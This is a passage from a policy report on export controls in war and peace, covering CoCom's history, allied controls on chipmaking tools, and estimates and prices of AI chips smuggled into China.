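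She also plays down China's leverage from rare earths, arguing that American firms could draw on stocks or buy through other countries. That may be true for a few months. But in 2025, when no war was using up its stocks, Washington gave up the Affiliates Rule to get relief from China's mineral controls.

Grinberg's most recent evidence is Western sanctions on Russia. In May 2022, once a quick Russian victory looked unlikely, Washington began to restrict goods such as engines, bulldozers and radio transmitters. It restricted intermediate goods next, then raw materials such as plastics and rubber after about 15 months of war. Chips do not fit this sequence, because BIS restricted exports of semiconductors and computers to Russia on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, when Western intelligence expected Kyiv to fall within days. Grinberg describes the first sanctions as punishment for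 an expected defeat of Ukraine. If so, governments sometimes ban strategic goods for reasons unrelated to conversion time.

Her forecast also applies least to the best AI chips. The theory explains why governments leave existing trade alone, but Nvidia now sells almost no accelerators to China. Wartime sales would therefore require Washington to start a trade that barely exists now.

### Munitions chips, AI accelerators and chipmaking tools

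The table applies the two conditions to three goods that American firms might sell to China. A short war here is one that leaders expect to last up to six months, and a long war is one they expect to last three years or more. The conversion times and predictions are this report's estimates, not Grinberg's, and they assume that China has no large stockpiles.

| Good | Conversion time (author's estimate) | American loss from a ban | Predicted policy in a short war | Predicted policy in a long war |
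|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature chips for munitions | 1 to 6 months | Small, because other buyers exist | Ban | Ban |
| AI accelerators | 1 to 6 months with existing models; 6 to 18 months for a new military system | Small while sales to China are near zero | Ban | Ban |
| Chipmaking tools | 17 months to 4 years | Large, because China is a major customer | Allow what is already legal | Ban, unless the stakes are low |

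A drone factory could solder an imported chip into a guidance board within weeks, while a missile takes months to assemble and test. Mature chips therefore belong on the export control list from the first day of a war. But a ban might achieve little, because China makes many of these chips itself.

The time it takes to convert accelerators to military use depends on the task. A data centre with spare power could use new ones within weeks to run existing models, for example to sort satellite images. Training a new model and building it into weapons would take longer. An exporter cannot sell a chip for only the slower use, so export policy has to be based on the faster one.

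The estimate for tools is 17 to 48 months, the sum of four stages. Building and delivering a machine might take 6 to 12 months, installing and tuning it another 6 to 12, and making and packaging the first chips 4 to 6 more. Those chips then need 1 to 18 months of their own. Stocks of tools, such as the lithography machines that IO+ reported at Chinese memory makers, would lengthen the total.

Grinberg suggests treating a product that needs maintenance as an unfinished good. Repairing an installed machine avoids the 12 to 24 months needed to deliver and install a new one, so a government that expected a two-year war might ban servicing but see little reason to ban new machines.

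Since 2022 the United States has done almost the reverse of what Britain did. In peacetime it has restricted advanced chipmaking tools and the best accelerators while leaving most mature chips on sale. Grinberg points out that a peacetime embargo on technology has to last indefinitely, because the target can catch up once it ends. In the notation above, L is unlimited, so every good meets the first condition and only the cost of a ban can keep it off the list. That would help explain why sales revenue and mineral supplies have mattered so much in Washington's reversals. But she cautions that lobbying and other aims shape trade policy far more in peace than in war.

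### Why a long war tightens controls on slow goods

Suppose a chipmaking tool takes 30 months to convert into weapons. A government that expects a six-month war gains no battlefield advantage by banning its sale. If the war is still going after six months and the government now expects three more years, a tool sold that day would yield weapons with six months of fighting left, which gives the government a reason to ban it. Mature chips were banned from the start, so the longer forecast tightens controls only on goods that convert slowly.

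Trade controls depend on how much longer a war will last, so they can loosen in its later stages, as Germany's did in 1917.

Mistakes about length are also more expensive for slow goods. A government that allows tool sales during a hopeful first six months cannot take the machines back, and they begin to yield weapons in the third year. Grinberg's rule uses a single expected length. A cautious government would also consider the chance that it is wrong, and would ban a product if

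p × H > V,

where p is the probability that the war outlasts the conversion time, H is the military harm if it does, and V is the value of the sale. With invented figures of $1 billion for H and $100 million for V, a ban is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%. Such a government might ban tools on the first day even if it thought a short war much more likely.

### Wrong forecasts, public anger and faster conversion

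Governments rarely forecast the length of a war correctly, Grinberg told MIT's news service in *Why countries trade with each other while fighting* (2025). Britain planned for about six months of war in 1914 and fought for 51, while France prepared for a long war in 1939 and was quickly defeated. Such errors do not refute a theory based on leaders' expectations, but they make it hard to use for prediction, because an analyst has to guess what leaders will believe. Leaders also disagree with each other. In August 1914 Lord Kitchener, the British war secretary, told his colleagues to prepare for at least three years of war, while the export lists were still based on a short one. Since leaders underestimate a war's length more often than they overestimate it, controls on slow goods that are still legal to trade will probably start out too loose.

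Public opinion, by contrast, pushes governments toward complete bans. Lord Esher, a British planner, warned before the war that the press and public would demand a complete ban on trade with Germany and that no government could resist them. Britain banned direct trade when the war began. The planners expected this to stop very little trade, because troops would fill the railways and ports for the first few weeks and goods could still travel through neutral countries. Officials then licensed exceptions. Industry had less influence than the public and rarely got restrictions lifted, though London's confectioners got sweets taken off the list of restricted exports within 15 days by showing that they sold them only to the colonies.

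Short wars show the influence of public feeling more clearly. Britain and Argentina cut off trade at the start of the Falklands War in 1982, as India and Pakistan did during the Kargil War. Both wars were brief and limited, so the theory predicts that most trade would have continued. Each side probably had little trade to lose, and a total ban could show resolve without much economic harm. American sales of accelerators to China are also small now, and they are far better known than most trade. A complete ban on the first day of a war therefore seems likely, even if leaders expect the fighting to last only weeks.

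AI may shorten conversion times. Grinberg accepts that faster transport and communication have already done so for all goods, but argues that wars have become shorter too, so conversion times have changed little relative to the length of wars. AI could change that for accelerators if it speeds up the writing of military software, the design of drones and the analysis of intelligence, because the chips that run it would become useful in war sooner. It would probably do less for chipmaking tools, because much of their conversion time goes into building machines, installing them and moving wafers through the factory. AI would then strengthen the case for banning accelerators in any war, while the policy on tools would still depend mainly on how long leaders expected the war to last.

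### Wartime powers that outlived their wars

Grinberg notes that laws against trading with the enemy usually exempt trade that the government licenses. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act on 6 October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The act forbade trade with the enemy except under a presidential licence, and section 5(b) gave the president powers over foreign exchange and gold. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used that section to close the country's banks. On 9 March Congress approved the closure and extended the section beyond wartime to any national emergency that a president declared.

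Modern American export controls descend from a separate act of 2 July 1940, which let the president restrict exports of military equipment, machine tools and materials in the interest of national defence while the United States was still neutral. Congress set the power to expire in June 1942 but kept extending it, even after the war. The Export Control Act of 26 February 1949 replaced it, partly because of post-war shortages and partly for security and foreign policy reasons. That act was also temporary, but Congress renewed it for two decades, mainly as the legal basis for the Cold War embargo, before passing the Export Administration Act of 1969.

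Emergency declarations, like statutes, could last for decades. Harry Truman declared a national emergency on 16 December 1950, during the Korean War, and it remained in force until 1978. In July 1963 the Treasury relied on it and the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 for its embargo regulations against Cuba. On 28 December 1977 Congress tried to restore the distinction between war and peace by confining section 5(b) of the 1917 act to wartime and creating a separate statute for peacetime emergencies, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But it let existing embargoes continue, and presidents kept renewing the one against Cuba every year.

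When the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in August 2001, presidents used the emergency statute to keep the act's regulations in force for the next 17 years. The Export Control Reform Act of 13 August 2018 gave the controls a permanent basis, and BIS issued its chip rules under that act. Britain's emergency law on exports also lasted for decades. Parliament passed it on 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, and did not pass a full replacement until 2002.

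A war with China might not bring the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 fully back into use. Its automatic ban on trade with the enemy begins when Congress declares war, which Congress last did in June 1942. In an undeclared war, the president would rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on emergency powers, which let officials choose which products to restrict. The 2018 act has no expiry date and does not depend on a war, so a ceasefire would leave the chip controls in force until the Bureau of Industry and Security or Congress changed them.

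## How long allies hold to a common embargo

American law would let the United States keep its chip controls in force long after a war with China. It has less control over chipmaking tools, because ASML is Dutch and many of the other machines come from Japan. Controls on those tools will last only as long as the Dutch and Japanese governments enforce them, by choice or under American pressure. The best evidence of how allies behave is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies used from 1949 to 1994 to restrict sales to communist countries. No other embargo on high technology has lasted as long.

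### How CoCom worked

The United States, Britain and France started the talks that led to CoCom, which began work in Paris on 1 January 1950 with seven members. West Germany joined that year and Japan in 1953, and membership eventually reached 17. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research arm of the US Congress, CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement of any kind (*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, 1979). The informality was meant to avoid debate and ratification in national parliaments, which West German officials told the OTA would hurt the embargo.

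The members kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear goods, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Members agreed not to sell some goods on that list at all, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to watch what buyers did with the rest. If an exporter wanted to sell an embargoed item, its government could ask for a one-time exception. Representatives met every week to consider these requests, and any member could block one.

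The committee could not punish anyone. Each government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted its own offenders. A member could also declare a sale to be in its national interest and go ahead despite objections. One American official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years. More often, governments settled awkward cases privately or never submitted them to the committee.

American aid helped bring the allies into the embargo. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but no president ever carried out the threat. By 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted another 39 years, so aid explains its start much better than its survival.

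### Shorter lists and more exceptions

The OTA reproduced estimates of the length of the embargo list, which two political scientists had compiled from published national lists and interviews.

| Date | Items on the embargo list |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The embargo list more than tripled around the Korean War, which began in June 1950. By August 1954, thirteen months after the armistice, it was about 40% shorter than at its peak. The number of items changed much less after 1958, but that number is a crude measure of the embargo's scope. "Computers" can be a single entry whether it covers every machine or only the fastest, and most later revisions only updated the technical limits.

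Exceptions are a better guide to the 1970s. The value of exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, more than a tenfold increase after inflation. In 1978 members approved 1,035 requests, 500 of them American. The United States was the strictest member, but its firms led the world in computers, the product buyers in the East most wanted. Approved computer sales grew from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. The OTA puts computers at 63% of the 1977 total, although $168 million is 79% of its own figure for all exceptions.

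CoCom refused only 31 of 1,087 requests in 1977, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. The committee appears stricter when requests are measured by value. In 1976 it approved requests worth $162 million and refused $24 million, while members withdrew requests worth another $187 million. A few very large sales could account for most of the withdrawn value. Exporters also did not submit requests for sales they knew had no chance of approval.

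The United States tried several times to widen the embargo, with less success as its allies grew richer. In 1962 it asked them to stop selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. West Germany made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not comply, and the pipeline opened only a year late. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States applied its sanctions to European companies working on another Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*).

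CoCom closed in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia. It keeps a common control list but names no target country, and each member decides what to license. CoCom formally existed for more than four decades, but the broad embargo of the Korean War years lasted only about four years.

### The embargo on China and the race to sell it computers

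During the Korean War, CoCom's members restricted trade with China even more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. They ended this "China differential" in 1957. The United States kept its total embargo for another 14 years, while British, French and Japanese firms built up business in China. A milder differential followed in the late 1960s, when CoCom simplified licensing for exports of 42 items to the Soviet Union but not to China. According to Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, the aim was to hinder China's nuclear weapons programme.

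President Richard Nixon lifted the American embargo in April 1971 because he wanted better relations with Beijing and wanted to placate allies who resented American restrictions that went beyond CoCom's. In June he published a list of 47 categories of goods that firms could sell to China. The State Department warned in 1972 that the differential hurt American firms most because it restricted their more advanced products. By March 1975 CoCom had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential, leaving only computers.

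China wanted computers to search for oil, and after the 1973 oil crisis several CoCom members wanted Chinese oil. In 1974 the French and Canadian subsidiaries of Control Data, an American company, competed to sell China the same machine, the Cyber 172. The French subsidiary won with a $6.7 million contract. The sale still needed American approval, and the French government pressed Washington for a decision. The Commerce Department wanted to restrict use of the data centre for at least three years. China refused, so Control Data offered to station a technician there for 18 months. Washington approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979, five years after the contract.

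American firms did not always fare better. In September 1975 the United States refused to let Burroughs sell China a comparable computer, because the machine had a wider range of uses and China would not allow on-site inspections. Three years later, the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM computer for a Chinese factory, and Japan and West Germany objected. IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the computer, and the Japanese government insisted that Japan, not the United States, was entitled to apply. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, CoCom's members agreed to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union.

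Commercial rivalry weakened the embargo, but Washington's changing view of China led to the biggest relaxations. The allies had asked for looser computer controls in 1968 without success. Even a weakening embargo caused long delays. The Cyber 172, for example, was already several years old when it reached China. In 1975 the CIA judged Chinese computers to be about ten years behind American ones, although China's political upheavals probably explain part of that lag.

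### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Toshiba Machine, a Japanese manufacturer, at first refused to sell computer-controlled milling machines restricted by CoCom to the Soviet Union. It reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. In the early 1980s it supplied the machines with the help of the trading company Itochu. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls.

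The companies shipped the goods directly rather than through a third country. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, and Norway's listed its part of the order as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers were still adjusting the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter propellers for submarines, making the submarines much harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts noticed the propellers in 1987. Washington then imposed sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and banned imports from Toshiba Machine.

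CoCom depended on officials in each country to check what their own companies were selling, and in this case officials in two countries accepted paperwork that misdescribed the goods. The sale also shows how one breach can lead to another. France had excused its own sale partly by arguing that its machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom didn't work very well anyway. Punishment was too rare to deter many sellers. Galeev and Sastry find no other case of evasion that led to a strong American response, and they attribute the response in this case partly to American fear of Japanese competition.

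But the case is also evidence that the ban had some effect. The propellers were more sophisticated than any the Soviet Union had made before, and it had gone to considerable trouble to get the machines.

### Did CoCom work, or did the Soviet economy fail?

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite the smuggling they describe. The economist Philip Hanson judged more cautiously in 1981 that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who had run export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of 2–5 years. A later Pentagon study, based on documents from a KGB defector, found that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates are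 hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon had an interest in showing that controls mattered.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology and that its main problem was putting it to use. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. But Soviet factory managers had quotas to meet, which installing a new process could make them miss. At one chemical plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. Soviet organisations also wasted what they obtained. Galeev and Sastry write that a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

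Lind and Mastanduno argue that China is much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. China makes about 80% of the world's exported solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivalled American models but was trained on fewer and weaker chips. On this view, an embargo like the one that barely held back the Soviet Union will hold China back even less, and the shortages it causes may speed up Chinese innovation.

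The solar and battery examples are weaker than they look, because the United States did not restrict those technologies. Foreign companies were free to sell China the equipment and train its engineers. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that China has made its greatest progress in industries without export controls. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, also blame the Soviet lag mainly on the Soviet system, but they think similar organisational problems hold China back. DeepSeek's later release is evidence against their view of China.

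China's skill at absorbing technology could also be a reason to keep the controls. Blocking the sale of a machine achieves nothing if the factory would have left it in a crate, but may delay a rival with capable engineers by years. Lind and Mastanduno's pessimism therefore depends on their other claim, that China gets most of what it wants despite the controls.

Better evidence could show whether the Soviet economy was the whole cause of the Soviet lag or CoCom was also an important cause. If the economy was the whole cause, the lag should have been about as long in industries that could legally buy Western plants as in those that could not. Hanson's work on chemicals suggests this, because Soviet plants still depended on Western suppliers even after large imports of equipment. If CoCom was an important cause, the lag should have shrunk when controls loosened in the 1970s. The Pentagon's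 figures for microelectronics suggest that it did, but Levin and colleagues say that the overall gap did not close. For China, the most useful measure would be the time between obtaining a foreign machine and producing a comparable one in volume, compared across industries with and without controls.

CoCom probably delayed particular weapons and components by a few years, as with the propellers, but the Soviet system seems to explain most of the wider lag. Even a leaky embargo can therefore be of some use to the countries that impose it, as long as they expect only a delay.

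### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

After the United States restricted exports of its chipmaking tools in October 2022, it asked the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Both did within a year. The table compares their initial rules.

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 |
| Delay after the American rule | Nearly 11 months | More than 9 months |
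| Legal basis | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation and a national decree | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |
| Tools covered | More precise DUV scanners and some tools for depositing thin layers | 23 types of tool |
| Destinations | Everywhere outside the EU | Everywhere, with a simpler process for 42 countries and territories |

Neither government named China as the target. The Dutch order, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), cites public security and the risk that advanced chips will end up in weapons. Japan left China off its list of 42 destinations, so exports there need individual permission from the trade ministry, as Jiji Press reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023). Japan's equipment list is broader than the original Dutch one. Eleven of its 23 items are deposition tools, and the rest include cleaning, etching and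 inspection machines, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

The present coalition has no committee like CoCom, whose decisions applied to all its members at once, and Chinese firms used the months between the American announcement and the allied rules to stockpile machines. The same thing happened with older DUV scanners. The United States restricted two ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, in October 2023 on the grounds that they contained American parts. The Dutch government took over their licensing only in September 2024, as tportal reported in *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

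Some of the Dutch controls have since become harder to undo. In November 2025 the more precise DUV scanners moved from the Dutch national list to the EU's common list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Every EU country must now require a licence for them, and the Netherlands cannot remove them from the list on its own. Scanners that align successive patterns to within 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres remain on the national list, which a Dutch minister can change by order. Dutch officials still decide individual licence applications for both groups, so a future government could loosen the controls without changing either list.

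China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. IO+ reported that ASML's finance chief estimated a full ban on servicing machines in China would cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. Japan's two largest toolmakers, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also have much to lose. CSIS found that their sales, like ASML's, grew faster in China than elsewhere between 2016 and 2024.

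The controls have cost these companies less than one might expect, because many older machines remain on sale and Chinese factories bought early in anticipation of tighter rules. It is unclear whether the Dutch and Japanese governments would accept a large and lasting loss of sales. The Dutch government has already rejected the MATCH Act, which would press it to go further, and says it prefers to judge exports case by case.

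### What would hold the coalition together in a war

The shared military threat that held CoCom together is much weaker today. Soviet forces faced Western Europe directly, and repeated crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded members of the danger. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has been building up its forces. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, and a former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch agreed to restrict exports of their tools only "under significant duress". South Korea fears being drawn into a war and has adopted no comparable controls of its own, although its companies follow the American rules.

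American aid has also ended, but Washington can threaten to use its foreign direct product rule against allied companies. That threat may weaken with use, because companies can design American parts out of their products. The American share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, which Lind and Mastanduno attribute to restrictions of this kind. Replacing American parts in a lithography machine would probably take much longer than in a satellite.

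The biggest change since CoCom is in the allies' trade with the target country. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, took at most 10% of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Germany, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals. But today's coalition needs far fewer members. CoCom had to keep up to 17 governments in agreement over a long list of goods, while the United States, the Netherlands and Japan supply most of the important chipmaking tools. The Dutch government expected its original rule to generate only about 20 licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each closely.

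Japan would probably support the embargo firmly in a war over Taiwan, since American forces would rely on their Japanese bases and China might attack them. Dutch policy is harder to predict. NATO's mutual defence commitment does not cover the western Pacific, and the Polish crisis of 1981 suggests that European governments may resist American sanctions over a conflict that does not threaten them directly. Chinese attacks on American forces, or heavy Chinese support for Russia in Europe, would make Dutch cooperation more likely. The Dutch government could then act quickly, because its rules let it revoke existing licences for foreign and security policy reasons.

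War would also reduce what the allies lose by banning exports. If fighting had already closed shipping routes and China had already cut off minerals, a ban would block few additional sales and provoke little further retaliation. Both drawbacks would return with peace, when Chinese chipmakers would want to replace worn machines and ASML and Tokyo Electron would want to win back their customers.

The Korean War is a rough guide to how long allies might keep up an embargo after a ceasefire, though it is only one case. CoCom cut its control list deeply about a year after the armistice and ended the China differential, its stricter controls on exports to China, after four years. The United States kept its own embargo for nearly 18 years. China was a small market then, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would probably face stronger pressure to resume sales than CoCom's members did in 1954, unless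 a new ceasefire looked likely to fail.

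## Smuggling, rerouting and what price gaps show about leakage

A government can lose control of the goods even if it keeps its rules in place and its allies on board, because private traders can profit from breaking a ban, and their potential profit grows as the ban becomes more effective.

### How a leak limits itself

When few banned goods get through, the price gap is wide, so smuggling is more profitable and more people do it. Their sales narrow the gap until another smuggler would barely cover the cost and the risk.

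Suppose smugglers buy a good in country A and lose a share q of their shipments to seizure. Let c be what they spend per unit on getting round the ban, including whatever they demand for risking prison. Competition among them then leads to

price in B = (price in A + c) / (1 − q).

In an invented example where the good costs $100 in A and c is $20, its price in B is $150 if customs officers seize one shipment in five, $240 if they seize half and $1,200 if they seize nine in ten. Each further tenth they seize raises the price by more than the last.

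A ban can therefore leak every day and still harm buyers in B. At $240, anyone in B with enough money can buy the good, but a buyer who will pay at most $200 goes without. If buyers in B used to pay $100 and still spend the same total, they get about 42% as many units as before.

Smugglers use the cheapest routes first, so c rises with the amount they carry. The formula describes a settled market, but after a crackdown smugglers need time to find new routes. Until they do, the price gap can be far wider than the cost of evasion, and anyone who still has a route makes a very large profit.

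### Napoleon's blockade and the American embargo

Historians have long disagreed about how badly Napoleon's ban on British goods leaked. The Swedish economist Eli Heckscher wrote in 1922 that enforcing the ban was hopeless and that it mainly moved money from the French customs service to smugglers and corrupt officials. Napoleon told his brother Louis, the king of Holland, to arrange where English smugglers could collect Dutch gin. The French historian François Crouzet accepted that officials were corrupt but found the ban effective from mid-1807 to mid-1808 and from spring 1810 to winter 1812.

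Trade records cannot show whether Heckscher was right, because customs clerks counted only goods that passed through the customs house. *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* (O'Rourke, 2005) finds that, relative to the long-run trend, British trade hardly changed in 1807–14, French and American imports halved, and American exports fell by a third. If smugglers brought in much of what was missing from the French records, French imports fell by less than half and Heckscher could be right.

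Prices reflect smuggling that customs records miss, because smuggled sugar adds to the supply in the same market as legal sugar. If smuggling had made the blockade ineffective, sugar in Amsterdam would have cost little more than in peacetime. The table gives O'Rourke's figures for how much more expensive imports from outside Europe were in 1807–12 than after the war. He measured French and Dutch prices relative to textiles, and German prices relative to cotton yarn.

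| Good | France | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 53% | 277% | 190% |
| Raw cotton | 124% | 90% | 169% |
| Pepper | 39% | 161% | no figure |
| Coffee | 50% | no figure | 197% |

Dutch sugar cost 577% more than it had before the wars. That figure overstates the effect of the blockade, because a slave revolt that began in 1791 had ruined the plantations of Saint-Domingue, a major source of Europe's sugar. The comparison with post-war prices is safer, though it also reflects wartime freight and insurance costs and Britain's own blockade of France.

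Prices of colonial goods support Crouzet's account, but prices of British textiles, the goods Napoleon most wanted to keep out, fit Heckscher's better. French textile prices peaked during the blockade, but no higher than they had earlier in the war, and O'Rourke estimates that the blockade raised them by only about 20% relative to wheat. Iron rose to 41% above its post-war level, and he cautiously suggests that this was because nobody smuggled raw iron. O'Rourke's annual averages are too coarse to test Crouzet's dates, although German yarn and iron prices spiked in 1810–11, within the second of Crouzet's periods.

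The American embargo of 1807–09 also leaked. President Thomas Jefferson complained of a "sudden and rank growth of fraud" among his own citizens. Yet the gap between Charleston and Liverpool cotton prices still reached 293.3% in the embargo's last two months, so a merchant who got a bale out could sell it in Liverpool for nearly four times its Charleston price. Large-scale smuggling would have closed much of that gap, so smuggling must have been limited.

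### How many AI chips reach China

No customs service counts smuggled accelerators either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated its estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

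Epoch AI, a research group, reached this figure in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of diversion, discounts them because some may be false, and then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. Its central assumption is that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, which the researchers base partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000. The second looks at resale inside China, where selling the chips on is legal and journalists have interviewed dealers. It multiplies the likely number of dealers by their likely sales and gives about 700,000.

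The agreement offers limited reassurance because both ranges are very wide. Two cases also make up nearly 90% of the alleged diversion, one involving employees of the American server maker Super Micro and the other Megaspeed. No court has ruled on most of the allegations. Other estimates don't provide independent support, because Epoch AI based its model of dealers' sales on the CNAS method, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach a third estimate, 452,000.

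Trade records give some separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, which is a serious leak, but only about 3% of the world's. That would give China about 9% of the world's AI computing power, even counting the smuggled chips.

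### What smuggled chips cost

The best price series is for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which no one may ship to China. Chinese traders quoted about 4 million yuan for one in late 2025 and more than 8 million by June 2026, according to Financial Times figures in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that three resellers were quoting about 22 million by early December. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) gives similar prices from Shenzhen but a much lower American price.

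| Date | Price in China | American price | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $0.59 million | $0.4 million (mid-2026 price) | 1.5 | Thubron |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $0.4 million | 2.8 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | $3.0–3.4 million | $0.5–0.6 million | 5–6 | Ferreira |
| December 2026 | $3 million | $0.77–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 | Freedom Bunker |

The ratio is uncertain because the sources give different American prices, but the gap in dollars has grown from roughly $0.2 million to between $1.8 million and $2.9 million a server. Several newspapers collected these quotes for the same machine over a year, and the quotes consistently show the gap widening.

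The restrictions are a more likely cause of the rise in Chinese rents over the last few weeks than growing demand for AI, which would have pushed up American rents too. The November rule on rented computing led data-centre operators in Southeast Asia to sell off chips, and the hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell about 7% from its October level. In China it rose nearly 10% from mid-November. Growing demand could also have raised Chinese prices over the whole year, when American prices seem to have risen as well.

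Prices also rose for older chips. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) reported that servers with the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Buyers who could not get newer chips were bidding for the older ones still available.

The formula above suggests that the price gap is now larger than smugglers' costs. For seizures alone to explain the gap, smugglers would have to be losing 60 to 85% of their shipments, which is hard to believe when dealers are still taking orders. More likely, enforcement has closed routes faster than smugglers have opened new ones, and those still in business are making large profits. Such profits attract newcomers, so the price should fall over the next year or so unless enforcement keeps tightening.

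### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre firm, is the best-documented case of slow enforcement. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025; in June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over and began a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the department's statement of 17 November 2026 announced no charges against the company.

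The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China rests largely on a gap between its imports and its inventory. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips could have been in transit or in storage, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that an internal review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

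Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months despite the "no sell" list. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

The case also shows how much enforcement depends on the laws of the countries that chips pass through. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's subsidiary a permit and is checking with customs whether any chips left the country. Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of Singaporean law. When Singapore opened an earlier case over Nvidia servers, its government stressed that it was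 acting on an anonymous tip about fraud, not enforcing American controls (Fortune, 2025).

Since January 2025, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations over chips worth billions of dollars. Most cases come too late to stop the chips, but they can expose a network's earlier shipments and raise the risk for the next network.

### Checking where chips are

Earlier detection would require a way to locate chips after export. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that officials or companies could introduce within about a year. The table shows six of them.

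| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low |
| Checking who owns and runs the customer | Established | Medium |
| Inspecting data centres by video | Relatively established | Medium |
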